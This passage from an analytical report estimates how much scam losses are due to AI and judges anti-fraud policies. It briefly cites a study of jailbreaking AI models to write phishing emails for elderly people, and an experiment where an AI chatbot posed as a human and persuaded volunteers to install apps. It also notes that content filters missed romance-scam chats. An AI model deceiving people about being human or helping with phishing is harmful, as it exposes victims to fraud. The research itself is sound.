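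With about 25 people in each group, a real difference of nearly 30 percentage points between the AI and the experts could go undetected by chance. Their tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email about a research project broad enough to interest everyone in their group, while the AI system wrote a separate email for each person.

Heiding and colleagues assume that an expert spends 30 minutes per recipient and so loses about $31 an hour at American wages, while using AI makes a profit of about $66 an hour. But in their experiment the experts sent the same email to the whole group. Dividing the 30 minutes among 24 people gives 75 seconds each, and the expert then makes about $48 an hour. The gap is therefore much smaller than the paper suggests, as long as one email suits everybody. They reply that a single email would not work on a larger and more varied audience, which is probably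 true, and there the AI system would have a real advantage.

All of these profits also depend on the share of clicks that lead to money. Heiding and colleagues had no data on this, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. At their lowest rate, 0.6%, even the fully automated emails earn less than an American wage. Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

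In a later experiment, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, about the same rate as for ordinary spam in the first experiment, though each of the older volunteers could receive up to three emails. The example in the paper is a short, general offer of free coffee, unlike the individually researched emails of 2024. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

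Heiding and Lermen included no emails written by people, so the 11% can't show whether AI makes phishing of older people more effective. One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, told them he had nearly lost money to a real scam. The scammer had convinced him, but his bank declined the transaction.

### A week of conversation with an AI system

Gressel and colleagues came closer to testing a whole scam. They asked volunteers to take part in a study of how people form relationships online, which involved chatting on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system that made small typing errors, paused before answering and kept to a made-up life story. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI system until the end. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

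Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI system suggested and 18% installed the one the human suggested. They also gave the AI system higher trust scores, and one called it "a very good listener". They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The difference in trust is fairly convincing (p = 0.007), but the difference in obedience is less so. Ten people did what the AI system asked and four did what the human asked. On an exact test for paired answers, that difference passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI system. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI system a productivity tool, each with a different excuse, so some volunteers may have had more use for the AI system's app.

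The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers may be more persuasive, because they have months of practice and the desperation of forced labour. But a worker like Koorimannil, who has more than 100 people to answer in a shift, can't give any of them the attention that the staff could give a few volunteers. An AI system can answer all of them patiently, which may be its biggest advantage over a real compound.

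Installing a free app is also much easier than sending a stranger your savings. The experiment suggests that AI can do the long middle part of a romance scam at least as well as a lightly trained person, but it did not test the final part, in which the victim pays. None of these three experiments used a cloned voice, so their results don't cover fake calls from a relative in trouble.

### Fraudulent pages on AI app builders

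Evidence from real scams is more plentiful but harder to connect to AI. The security company ZeroFox found about 10,600 fraudulent pages on nine app-building platforms, more than four times as many as two years earlier, according to Life.ru's summary of Bloomberg's story.

Some of that growth must reflect the growth of the platforms, since a service with more users will have more criminal users. ZeroFox may also have become better at finding the pages. And a page on one of these platforms may not have been made with AI, because ZeroFox, according to the Liberty Times, describes scammers abusing ordinary developer platforms as well as AI app builders. Another security company, Netcraft, could confirm that AI had helped make certain phishing pages because their makers had left some of the prompt text in them, including, on some pages, the AI system's own warning about phishing.

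Scammers also move between hosts. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Interisle, 2026) tracks phishing pages on free and cheap website accounts. The number of these pages fell between Interisle's 2024 and 2025 studies, largely because phishers used Google's Blogspot less, and then rose as phishers turned to other providers. So a scammer who puts a page on an AI platform might otherwise have put one somewhere else.

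ZeroFox's count of 10,600 is small compared with other counts. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Akamai, using data from its partner Bolster AI, recorded 6.4 million online scams between April and June 2026, twice as many as in July to September 2025. The two companies count different things, but ZeroFox's figure is only about 0.17% of Akamai's. According to the Liberty Times, ZeroFox itself says the scale is still relatively small but growing steeply.

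An AI site builder saves a scammer a little money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns* lists the professional version of one such service at $20 a month. The scammer might otherwise buy a phishing service for under $100 or the $200 copy of an investment site. That saving matters to a teenager with no money or technical skill, but hardly at all to a compound that takes tens of thousands of dollars from a single victim. AI site builders will therefore probably increase the number of scammers and fake pages more than they increase the largest losses.

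Proofpoint, which sells email security, reported in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it had seen little effect from AI-written emails but thought AI website builders had made it much easier for criminals to get started.

Other counts don't separate the effect of AI from that of the services scammers buy with it. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw nearly 15 times as many attacks of one type that gets around identity checks in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Huntress attributes much of this increase to criminal subscription services that bundle phishing kits, infrastructure and AI. Axios adds that most cybercriminals lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI.

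Akamai found that the average phishing attack lasted 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, down from 48 days at the end of 2025, and attributed the drop partly to AI. It is hard to tell whether this change favors scammers. They might be using AI to replace their pages faster and so avoid detection, but defenders also use AI and might be removing pages sooner.

### What AI companies know about scammers

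The companies that make AI models can see how people use them, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. Heiding and Lermen cite a report in which OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks that used its models, and another in which Anthropic describes acting against abuse of Claude. These reports are good evidence that criminals use the models, but they don't show how much money the criminals made, and they leave out any networks the companies never noticed.

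Romance scams can be hard for companies to detect. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All of them said they used ChatGPT every day, and 30 said they hid their location with a VPN. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, improve their tone or draft a reply. A request to make a message sound warmer looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or an ordinary user of a dating site. Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, including OpenAI's, and the filters flagged none of them.

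Some scammers use AI models without dealing with the companies that make them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies global security, worked with the Associated Press and interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. It then examined the source code of two sets of tools the scammers had used, both sold by other companies that had built leading AI models into them. An AI company whose model is used this way may see its customer only as a translation business with many users.

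According to the Associated Press, ChatGPT and Gemini were the main models behind such tools, and scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. That figure, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, is the total income of the scammers the company could trace, including what they would have taken with an ordinary translation program.

### Black markets, advertising and forced labour

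Much of what Bloomberg's story describes is a market, though the story emphasizes AI. Its largest example is Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace that ran mainly on the messaging service Telegram. Xinbi started in about 2022 and had processed more than $24 billion when the U.S. government sanctioned it in September 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026).

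The Xinbi marketplace let criminals trade without having to trust each other, because it held the buyer's money until the seller delivered. The Record's *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* reports that it had more than 4,600 vendors, whose goods and services included stolen personal data, money laundering and deepfake tools. Being able to hire a money launderer probably does more than any AI tool to explain the small, mobile groups in Bloomberg's story.

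The $24 billion should not be added to any estimate of losses. It is the value of all transactions over about four years, so money that passed through the marketplace several times is counted each time. Some of the stolen money certainly went through it. According to Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* (2026), a Secret Service agent told reporters that her team had followed $800,000 from a victim in Virginia through Xinbi's network.

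Scammers rebuild such markets quickly, which shows that they depend on them. Xinbi grew after Telegram closed a similar marketplace, Huione Guarantee, which had handled $31 billion. American authorities seized $52.8 million from wallets connected to Xinbi, or about 0.2% of the money it had processed. The investigators who assisted the authorities expect Xinbi's operators to try to relaunch it.

Social media companies also contribute to scams by selling advertising to scammers. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, reports in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) that criminals are using paid advertising to reach victims on a large scale. Meta told Bloomberg that it had removed 65 million scam advertisements since last year. AI can produce the pictures and text for such an advertisement, but the platform would deliver it to viewers just as well if a person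 had made it.

Forced labour is the cause that AI seems most likely to replace, since language models can do what most of the captives do. This had not happened when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews in 2025. Insiders told them that the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. In the invented example above, the workers earned a wage, but a gang that pays its workers little or nothing saves much less by replacing them.

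Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown on the Thai border in late 2025, the Associated Press found. Amerhauser and Goodwin attribute the compounds' survival mainly to political protection, which lets the owners hold thousands of people with little fear of the police. Gressel and colleagues expect the gangs to automate more as AI gets cheaper and raids continue. So far, AI seems mostly to have increased what each captive can do. For example, Koorimannil, who speaks Malayalam, could pose as a Singaporean woman to a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey in the same month.

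## Estimating how much of the loss is due to AI

The amount scammers steal "with AI" can mean two things. An AI-involved loss comes from a scam in which the scammer used AI at some stage. An AI-attributable loss is one that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without AI. Investigators can in principle measure AI-involved losses by finding out what scammers did. To measure AI-attributable losses, they also have to estimate what the scammers would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe.

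### Three invented gangs

Suppose three gangs each take $1 million in a year. Gang A runs romance scams and uses a language model to translate every message. If it went back to its old, clumsier translation program, it would lose only a few victims. Gang B mostly sends fake invoices, but it also takes $100,000 by cloning the voices of people's grandchildren, which it couldn't do without AI. Gang C takes $50,000 through fake shops that it builds and runs with AI, and spends the profit on hiring more scam callers, who use no AI and take another $350,000.

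| Gang | Would have taken without AI | AI-involved loss | AI-attributable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $970,000 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $900,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| C | $600,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |

Gang A's AI-involved losses are 20 times Gang C's, but AI causes about 13 times as much loss in Gang C as in Gang A. Gang C is probably the least typical of the three, because most AI-attributable losses should come from scams that use AI directly. Even so, a count of scams that involve AI can greatly overstate or understate how much AI adds to losses. The available American counts are all attempts to measure involvement.

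### Complaints to the FBI that mention AI

The largest official count comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI related", with losses of $893,346,472. They made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. The FBI did not use the label in earlier years, so the figures can't show a trend.

The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The complaint doesn't need to include evidence that the scammer used AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" would naturally mention AI, even if the scammer never used it.

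That may help explain why investment scams account for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Such complaints also account for a much larger share of losses from investment scams than from other common scams.

| Type of complaint | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
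| Romance and other false relationships | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | $3.7 million | 0.7% |

The romance figure of 2% is almost certainly too low as a measure of AI's involvement, because victims can't report a translation tool they never saw. Romance-scam insiders described daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues. Even if American victims mostly deal with other gangs, it is hard to believe that AI played a part in so small a share of their losses.

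The FBI's breakdown by type is also incomplete, covering only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses. The table doesn't show what the other 8,868 complaints were about, which makes it harder to judge what kinds of complaints the label covers.

The FBI writes that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". But the gap would be the same if most of the other scammers had not used AI. The interviews with insiders are much better evidence that victims don't notice AI.

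Some news reports treated the label as proof. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", although the FBI had confirmed only that the complaints mentioned AI. The FBI's wording may have encouraged this, because its report refers in some places to scams "involving AI" and in others to scams with a "likely AI-nexus".

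SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" in a heading. That is probably right for AI-involved losses, since undetected use of AI is likely to outweigh mistaken mentions of it. But AI-attributable losses could be far less than $893 million if most of these scammers were like Gang A.

Voice cloning is one of the uses where AI is most likely to have caused the loss. In its section on AI, the FBI reports a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble. That is less than 1% of the losses in complaints that mention AI.

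### Gallup's question about AI and deepfakes

Gallup's survey gives a higher share. Gallup asked people about their household's most costly scam in 2025: "Did the scam include any of the following?" The list covered common features, such as a website that collected personal information (40% said yes) or a fee paid in advance (24%). Twelve percent said yes to "AI or a deepfake".

Gallup asked this question only of the 472 people who said a scammer had taken money from them or someone in their household, so the 12% is about 57 people. In about two-fifths of these cases, the victim was another member of the household, and the respondent may have known little about how the scam worked.

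The published margin of error for this group is 5.2 percentage points, which applies to results near 50%. For a result of 12%, the same calculation gives a margin of about 3.4 points, or a range from 9% to 15%. Neither margin accounts for respondents being wrong about whether AI was involved. Gallup left them to judge that, and warns that AI may be hard to detect.

Victims can fail to notice good AI, as the volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' experiment did. But people who have heard a lot about deepfakes may also suspect AI in an ordinary scam. The FBI warned the public about generative AI in fraud in December 2024, and it published an infographic about deepfake scams with a bankers' foundation in September 2025, four months before Gallup's survey. Later coverage was less careful. *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen,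 2026) gives a much larger figure in its headline than the $893 million the FBI had reported three months earlier. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to admit being scammed by advanced technology than falling for a clumsy email.

Even a little false suspicion makes a big difference. Suppose victims notice AI in one-fifth of the scams that use it. The true share of scams with AI then depends on how often victims of other scams wrongly suspect it:

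| Victims of scams without AI who suspect it anyway | True share of scams with AI, if 12% of all victims say yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 12% | 0% |

Nobody has measured either rate among scam victims in a way that would show which row is closest. The insiders' accounts make the bottom row very unlikely, but they come from one part of the scam business and can't show whether 20% or 60% is closer.

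The FBI's figures by age are similarly ambiguous. Complainants under 18 mentioned AI in 2.7% of complaints, compared with 1.6% for people aged 60 and over. Criminals may use AI more often against teenagers, for example to make fake sexual images for blackmail, or teenagers may be quicker to recognise AI or to suspect it.

Gallup's 12% is also a share of scams, not of money lost. In the FBI's data, complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for the rest. If the same ratio held for the scams in Gallup's survey, the 12% would account for 21% of the money. If scams with AI cost half as much as others, they would account for 6%.

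### Are scams with AI 4.5 times more profitable?

If scammers who use AI earn several times more than those who don't, most of the AI users' earnings could be due to AI. INTERPOL's figure of 4.5 times, which it took from Chainalysis, seems to support this. INTERPOL wrote in its assessment that AI-enabled schemes "are estimated to be" that much more profitable, but left those words out of its press release.

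Chainalysis made a narrower comparison, which its head of cyber threat intelligence described to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026). The company compared cryptocurrency scams that had visible blockchain links to Chinese AI vendors with all other cryptocurrency scams. These vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models.

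| | Linked to AI vendors | Not linked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures are for revenue, not profit. Chainalysis did not subtract wages, advertising or the cost of laundering the money, so scams with AI could be more or less than 4.5 times as profitable. The comparison also covers only cryptocurrency scams, but INTERPOL applied the result to fraud in general. Cryptocurrency scams took an estimated $17 billion worldwide in 2025, about 4% of GASA's total.

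Chainalysis also didn't compare scams that use AI with scams that don't. Burns Koven told the senators that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a credit card is therefore in the "not linked" group.

The biggest problem is that large operations may buy more AI tools. A gang with hundreds of workers has more use for face-swap software than a man working alone, and more money to pay for it. Suppose large operations take $6 million each and small ones $500,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If half of the AI buyers are large but only 4% of the non-buyers are, the buyers average $3.25 million and the non-buyers $720,000, which is almost exactly the ratio Chainalysis found.

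Chainalysis's other results make this explanation more plausible. A version of its report in Asia Times says that scams using phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. It also says that some phishing kits probably cost less than $500. If the kits caused the difference, any small scammer could multiply his income by nearly 700 by buying one. It is much more likely that the scammers who buy kits were already running bigger operations, and the same could easily be true of those who buy AI.

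Burns Koven thinks the higher number of transfers suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and that the larger sums suggest it makes the bigger scams more persuasive. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. Revenue and transfers per day are both about nine times higher, so the linked scams seem to receive more payments rather than larger ones. They could do this by persuading a higher share of people, but also by contacting more people or employing more staff.

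Chainalysis compared different operations with each other, not the same operation with and without AI. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* nevertheless describes the result as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

### Applying the shares to $442 billion

It is tempting to multiply GASA's total by one of the American shares.

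| Share | What it measures | Share of $442 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Complaints to the FBI that mention AI | $9.8 billion |
| 4.3% | Losses in those complaints | $18.9 billion |
| 12% | Scams that Gallup's respondents thought included AI or a deepfake | $53.0 billion |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, and none is an estimate of AI's contribution to the $442 billion. Both sources cover only the United States, which accounts for about 15% of GASA's total. They also cover 2025, while GASA's figure mostly covers 2024, when scammers had weaker AI tools and probably used them less.

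The 2.2% and the 12% are shares of cases, so multiplying them by an amount of money assumes that scams with AI cost as much as other scams. The 4.3% is a share of money, but it includes companies' losses, which GASA's survey leaves out.

The mix of scams also differs between GASA's data and the FBI's. Shopping scams were very common among GASA's respondents, and the closest category in the FBI's data has an AI share of 0.7%, a tenth of the share for investment scams. Applying the shopping share to all of GASA's losses would attribute about $3 billion to AI, while applying the investment share would attribute about $32 billion. GASA also removed the largest reported losses, while large investment losses make up much of the FBI's total.

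Even a correct figure for losses to scams that involve AI would be little help in estimating how much of those losses AI caused. If AI explained all of the difference that Chainalysis found, the linked scams would have earned $719,000 without it instead of $3.2 million, so about 78% of what they took would be attributable to AI. If the size of the operations explained all of the difference, none of it would be. Taking Gallup's 12% at face value, the part of the $442 billion attributable to AI could be anything from nothing to about $41 billion. This range is also unreliable, because it depends on the same mismatched inputs.

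### What data would give a real estimate

A survey could at least measure how often victims suspect AI by mistake. GASA or Gallup could ask some respondents about a scam they fell for before 2018, when very few scammers could have made a deepfake or used a capable chatbot. If 8% of them said it involved AI, roughly 8% of the answers about recent scams might be wrong too. The survey could also ask people who reported AI how they knew, since a scammer's face glitching during a video call is better evidence than a feeling that the messages were too polished.

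Case files would be a better guide to AI-involved losses. Investigators could draw a random sample of cases, with extra cases from the largest losses, and search chat logs, seized phones and payments to software vendors for signs of AI. They would record which stage of the scam AI helped with and how strong the evidence was. Two people would code each case separately to measure how often they disagree. Some of this evidence already exists, such as the source code C4ADS examined and the records Koorimannil smuggled out. But police mostly have such evidence from gangs they have caught, which may use less AI than those they haven't.

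Estimating how much of the loss is due to AI requires a comparison over time, and one way to make it is to compare countries with different languages. Few scammers speak Finnish, so good machine translation should have made Finns much easier to reach. It should have made less difference in Britain, because scammers could already write in English. If losses rose much faster in Finland than in Britain once the tools spread, translation would be a likely cause. Researchers would need figures from both countries that weren't affected by changes in reporting, and would have to allow for other changes, such as a new rule for banks in one of them.

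Chainalysis could also improve its comparison with data it probably already has. The blockchain records the date of every payment, so the company could check how much each operation earned before and after it first paid an AI vendor. It could then compare the change with that of similar operations that had not yet paid one. If income jumped only after the purchase, AI would be a more convincing explanation than size. Some doubt would remain, because an operation may buy AI software and hire more workers at the same time.

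## Judging which measures reduce scam losses

Companies and governments try to stop scams at every stage, from the first advert to the laundering of the money. Most publish counts of what they did, such as adverts removed or accounts closed, but these counts don't show whether victims lost less than they would have otherwise. To find that out, an evaluator has to count losses the same way before and after a measure, compare them with losses where it didn't apply, and check whether scams moved elsewhere. The most useful attempt so far is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of Britain's refund rule.

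### AI accounts and scam adverts

AI companies can train models to refuse scammers' requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. They pay for this themselves, though honest users are also worse off when a model refuses a harmless request. Counts of closed accounts don't show whether victims kept more of their money, because a gang that loses its account can open another, switch to a rival company's model or run a downloadable one on its own computers. If investigators knew the gang's cryptocurrency wallets, a better test would be to check whether its income fell after the ban and stayed down.

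Social media companies remove scam adverts and fake accounts. Meta says it removed 65 million scam adverts, as many as 94% of them before anyone reported them, and more than 16 million accounts linked to scam centres, according to the Liberty Times. These figures show that Meta finds scam adverts on a huge scale, mostly without users' help, but not whether people now see fewer of them. The 65 million could be nearly all the scam adverts placed or only a tenth of them, and the number removed would also rise if scammers placed more.

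The 94% is a share of the adverts Meta removed, so it leaves out any that Meta never found. Several people can also lose money to an advert before anyone reports it. In GASA's 2025 survey, 27% of people said they had never reported a scam attempt to a platform, and about a third of those who had reported one said the platform took no action. Meta could measure progress by having outsiders check a random sample of the adverts people see each quarter, then publishing the share that were scams. Removing more adverts would reduce Meta's advertising income and increase its spending on moderators' wages.

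Amazon's figures are closer to a measure of harm. In GASA's report, Amazon says that in 2024 it helped take down more than 55,000 phishing sites and 12,000 scam phone numbers, and that this contributed to a 15% fall in the number of customers who reported being affected by people impersonating the company. But scammers may have started impersonating other companies instead.

### Calls and text messages

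Phone companies can block suspicious calls and texts, and governments can restrict the equipment scammers use. PYMNTS's *Congress Wants to Unplug the Scam Call Factory* (2026) describes a bipartisan American bill to ban SIM boxes, devices that make overseas calls look local. The bill has not become law, so it has no results yet. Even if it passes, scammers could still call through messaging apps.

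A new rule could easily get credit for a fall in scams that began before it. Stricter rules for text messages began in Australia on 1 July 2026, according to Darko (2026) in *Finally! Text Scammers Just Lost Their Biggest Weapon in Australia*. But reports of text scams there had already fallen by 62%, from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, according to CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply*. If the rules had started 18 months earlier, they would have appeared to cause that fall.

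Over the same period, Australians' losses to scams on websites and social media rose by 21%, and their total reported losses rose to A$2.18 billion. CHOICE, a consumer group, thinks scammers are moving from phones to the internet. The fall in the number of reports and the rise in dollars lost fit that explanation, but they can't show how many scammers moved. Anyone evaluating the 2026 rules should use the lower 2025 level as the baseline and count losses across all channels.

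### Payment checks and delays

Banks can compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, show a warning, hold a payment or phone the customer. British banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to customers to "break the spell". Stopping the payment matters because the money is hard to get back. Under the British refund rule, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in eligible claims.

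Several countries now let banks or the police slow payments. GASA's report describes a Philippine law that lets banks temporarily hold suspicious funds and an order from Brazil's central bank that banks reject payments they suspect are fraudulent. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed. In the United States, *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee backed giving banks more time before they release funds.

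Honest customers bear much of the burden of anti-scam measures, because scams are a tiny share of payments. After the refund rule began, British customers lost about £116 to scams for every £1 million they sent through Faster Payments, the main system for bank transfers. If a bank held only payments that were 100 times as risky as average, about 1.2% of the money it held would be going to scammers, and the rest would be legitimate payments.

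There is little evidence on how much payment delays reduce losses by themselves. One British firm introduced payment holds, new detection models, clearer name checks and more warnings, and told Frontier Economics that its losses were about 50% lower than forecast. The firm made all these changes in one programme, so its result can't show which of them helped. The forecast could also have been too high.

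### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer themselves. They must usually pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 or refuse a claim if the customer was too careless, but they can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

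The rule gives banks a financial reason to prevent scams. Under an earlier voluntary code, members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded far less. Banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing. They now pay half, which gives them a reason to find and close the accounts scammers use.

Frontier Economics, which the Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate the rule, found that losses in the first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms' total refund bill hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Whether the rule was worth the cost depends on what else one counts:

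| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Assumed fall in losses not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in international scam losses, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to 8 |

Frontier Economics believes the true net benefit is positive, because without the rule scams would probably have grown as online payments increased and scammers' AI tools improved. That is plausible, but the firm could not estimate the growth. It also left out benefits such as less distress for victims, and costs such as any scams the rule pushed towards cryptocurrency. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though they were already rising before the rule.

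The main weakness is that there was no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Frontier Economics instead checked whether the firms with the most money at stake had improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

This is good evidence that the rule had some effect, but it probably overstates the size of that effect. Firms with unusually high rates in 2023 would tend to improve even without the rule, because such rates are partly bad luck. Some also had weak controls and may have been catching up. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially", but the Payment Systems Regulator announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy".

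The result also depends on the date assigned to each scam. The banking trade association UK Finance reported a *rise* in scam claims in 2025. It counts a claim when the bank closes it, while Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim pays. If a man sends money to a fake broker in March 2024, realises in June 2025 and has his claim closed later that year, Frontier Economics counts the loss in 2024 and UK Finance counts it in 2025.

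Counting losses by payment date is better for judging the rule, but it misses recent scams that victims haven't noticed yet. To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Victims may take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams, so the 21% fall is weak evidence about some of the largest losses. If scammers switched from quick scams to slow ones, measured losses would fall even if victims lost just as much.

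The fall may not have lasted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began. Some of that money could be for older scams that victims had only just noticed. The regulator planned to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to its policy roadmap.

### Australia and Singapore

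Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more of the companies whose services scammers use, requiring banks, phone companies and some digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The law took effect in February 2025, but most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from ASIC, the regulator that will oversee the banks. Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which will hear victims' complaints, by 1 September 2026. They could face a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

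In May 2026, the Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) set out the government's plan for refunds. Companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, which account for most complaints but only a small fraction of the money. For larger losses, companies that had broken their duties would pay, normally in equal shares. They couldn't reduce their share by blaming a service outside the framework. CHOICE points out that the framework leaves out email, dating apps, online marketplaces, app stores and gaming platforms.

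Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began on 16 December 2024, is much narrower. It covers phishing scams in which a victim enters account details on a fake website and the scammer uses them to take money. Banks must send payment alerts, let customers freeze their accounts at any hour and delay risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new security token. Phone companies must filter texts for scam links and block texts from unauthorised senders. If the bank failed in its duties, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company failed, it pays instead. If neither failed, the victim gets nothing under the framework.

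| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | Most duties in March 2027 | December 2024 |
| Companies covered | Payment firms | Banks, phone companies, some platforms | Banks, some payment firms, phone companies |
| Main losses covered | Domestic transfers made by the victim | Scams involving the covered services | Phishing payments made by the scammer |
| Does a company have to be at fault? | No | Not below A$3,000 (proposed) | Yes |
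| Who pays | Both banks, half each | Companies at fault, equally (proposed) | The bank first, then the phone company |

How much a victim gets back depends on the country. Suppose a woman sees a fake investment advert and sends the equivalent of £20,000 to a bank account in her own country. In Britain, the sending and receiving banks would normally refund at least £19,900, though the rule wouldn't cover her if she had paid through a cryptocurrency exchange. In Australia, her refund would depend on whether a bank, platform or phone company had broken its duties. In Singapore, she would get nothing under the framework because she made the payment herself.

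Neither Australia nor Singapore has a result comparable to Britain's. Australia's reported losses peaked in 2022 and had fallen by about 30% by 2025, before the new duties began. Singapore's police reported that scam losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. But victims make the transfer themselves in most of the cases the police record, so the framework can't have caused much of that fall. A fair test would measure phishing losses separately and check whether other scams grew.

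### Arrests and seizures

Arrests can stop a gang, and seizures can return money to its victims. Taxpayers pay most of the cost. In GASA's 2025 report, a Europol official describes an operation across several countries against a fake trading platform used to cheat more than 100 people out of millions of euros. The operation surely protected some people, but the police can't observe how much the gang would have stolen otherwise.

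GASA says in its 2026 policy agenda that only a very small share of fraud cases lead to a prosecution or conviction. Gangs also move, as they seem to have done after the crackdown on the Thai border, so a fall in the number of compounds near one border is not enough to show that losses fell. An evaluation of a raid should track victims' losses for at least a year afterwards in every country the gang targeted.

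### Who should pay

GASA's 2025 report ends with ten recommendations:

1. Run permanent national awareness campaigns.
2. Set up national helplines for victims.
3. Offer victims financial, legal and psychological support.
4. Have phone and technology companies block scams before they reach people.
5. Make fraud easier to trace across borders.
6. Link national anti-scam centres.
7. Share scam data worldwide.
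8. Make service providers liable for fraud committed through their platforms.
9. Let providers warn, block and take down without too much legal risk.
10. Create a global network to investigate and prosecute scammers.

GASA says that experts identified these actions at its events, but it doesn't estimate how much money any of them would save. The eighth and ninth also need careful balancing, because a bank that has to repay every scam it lets through but owes nothing for blocking an honest payment would save money by blocking too many. Customers would need a quick way to appeal blocked payments.

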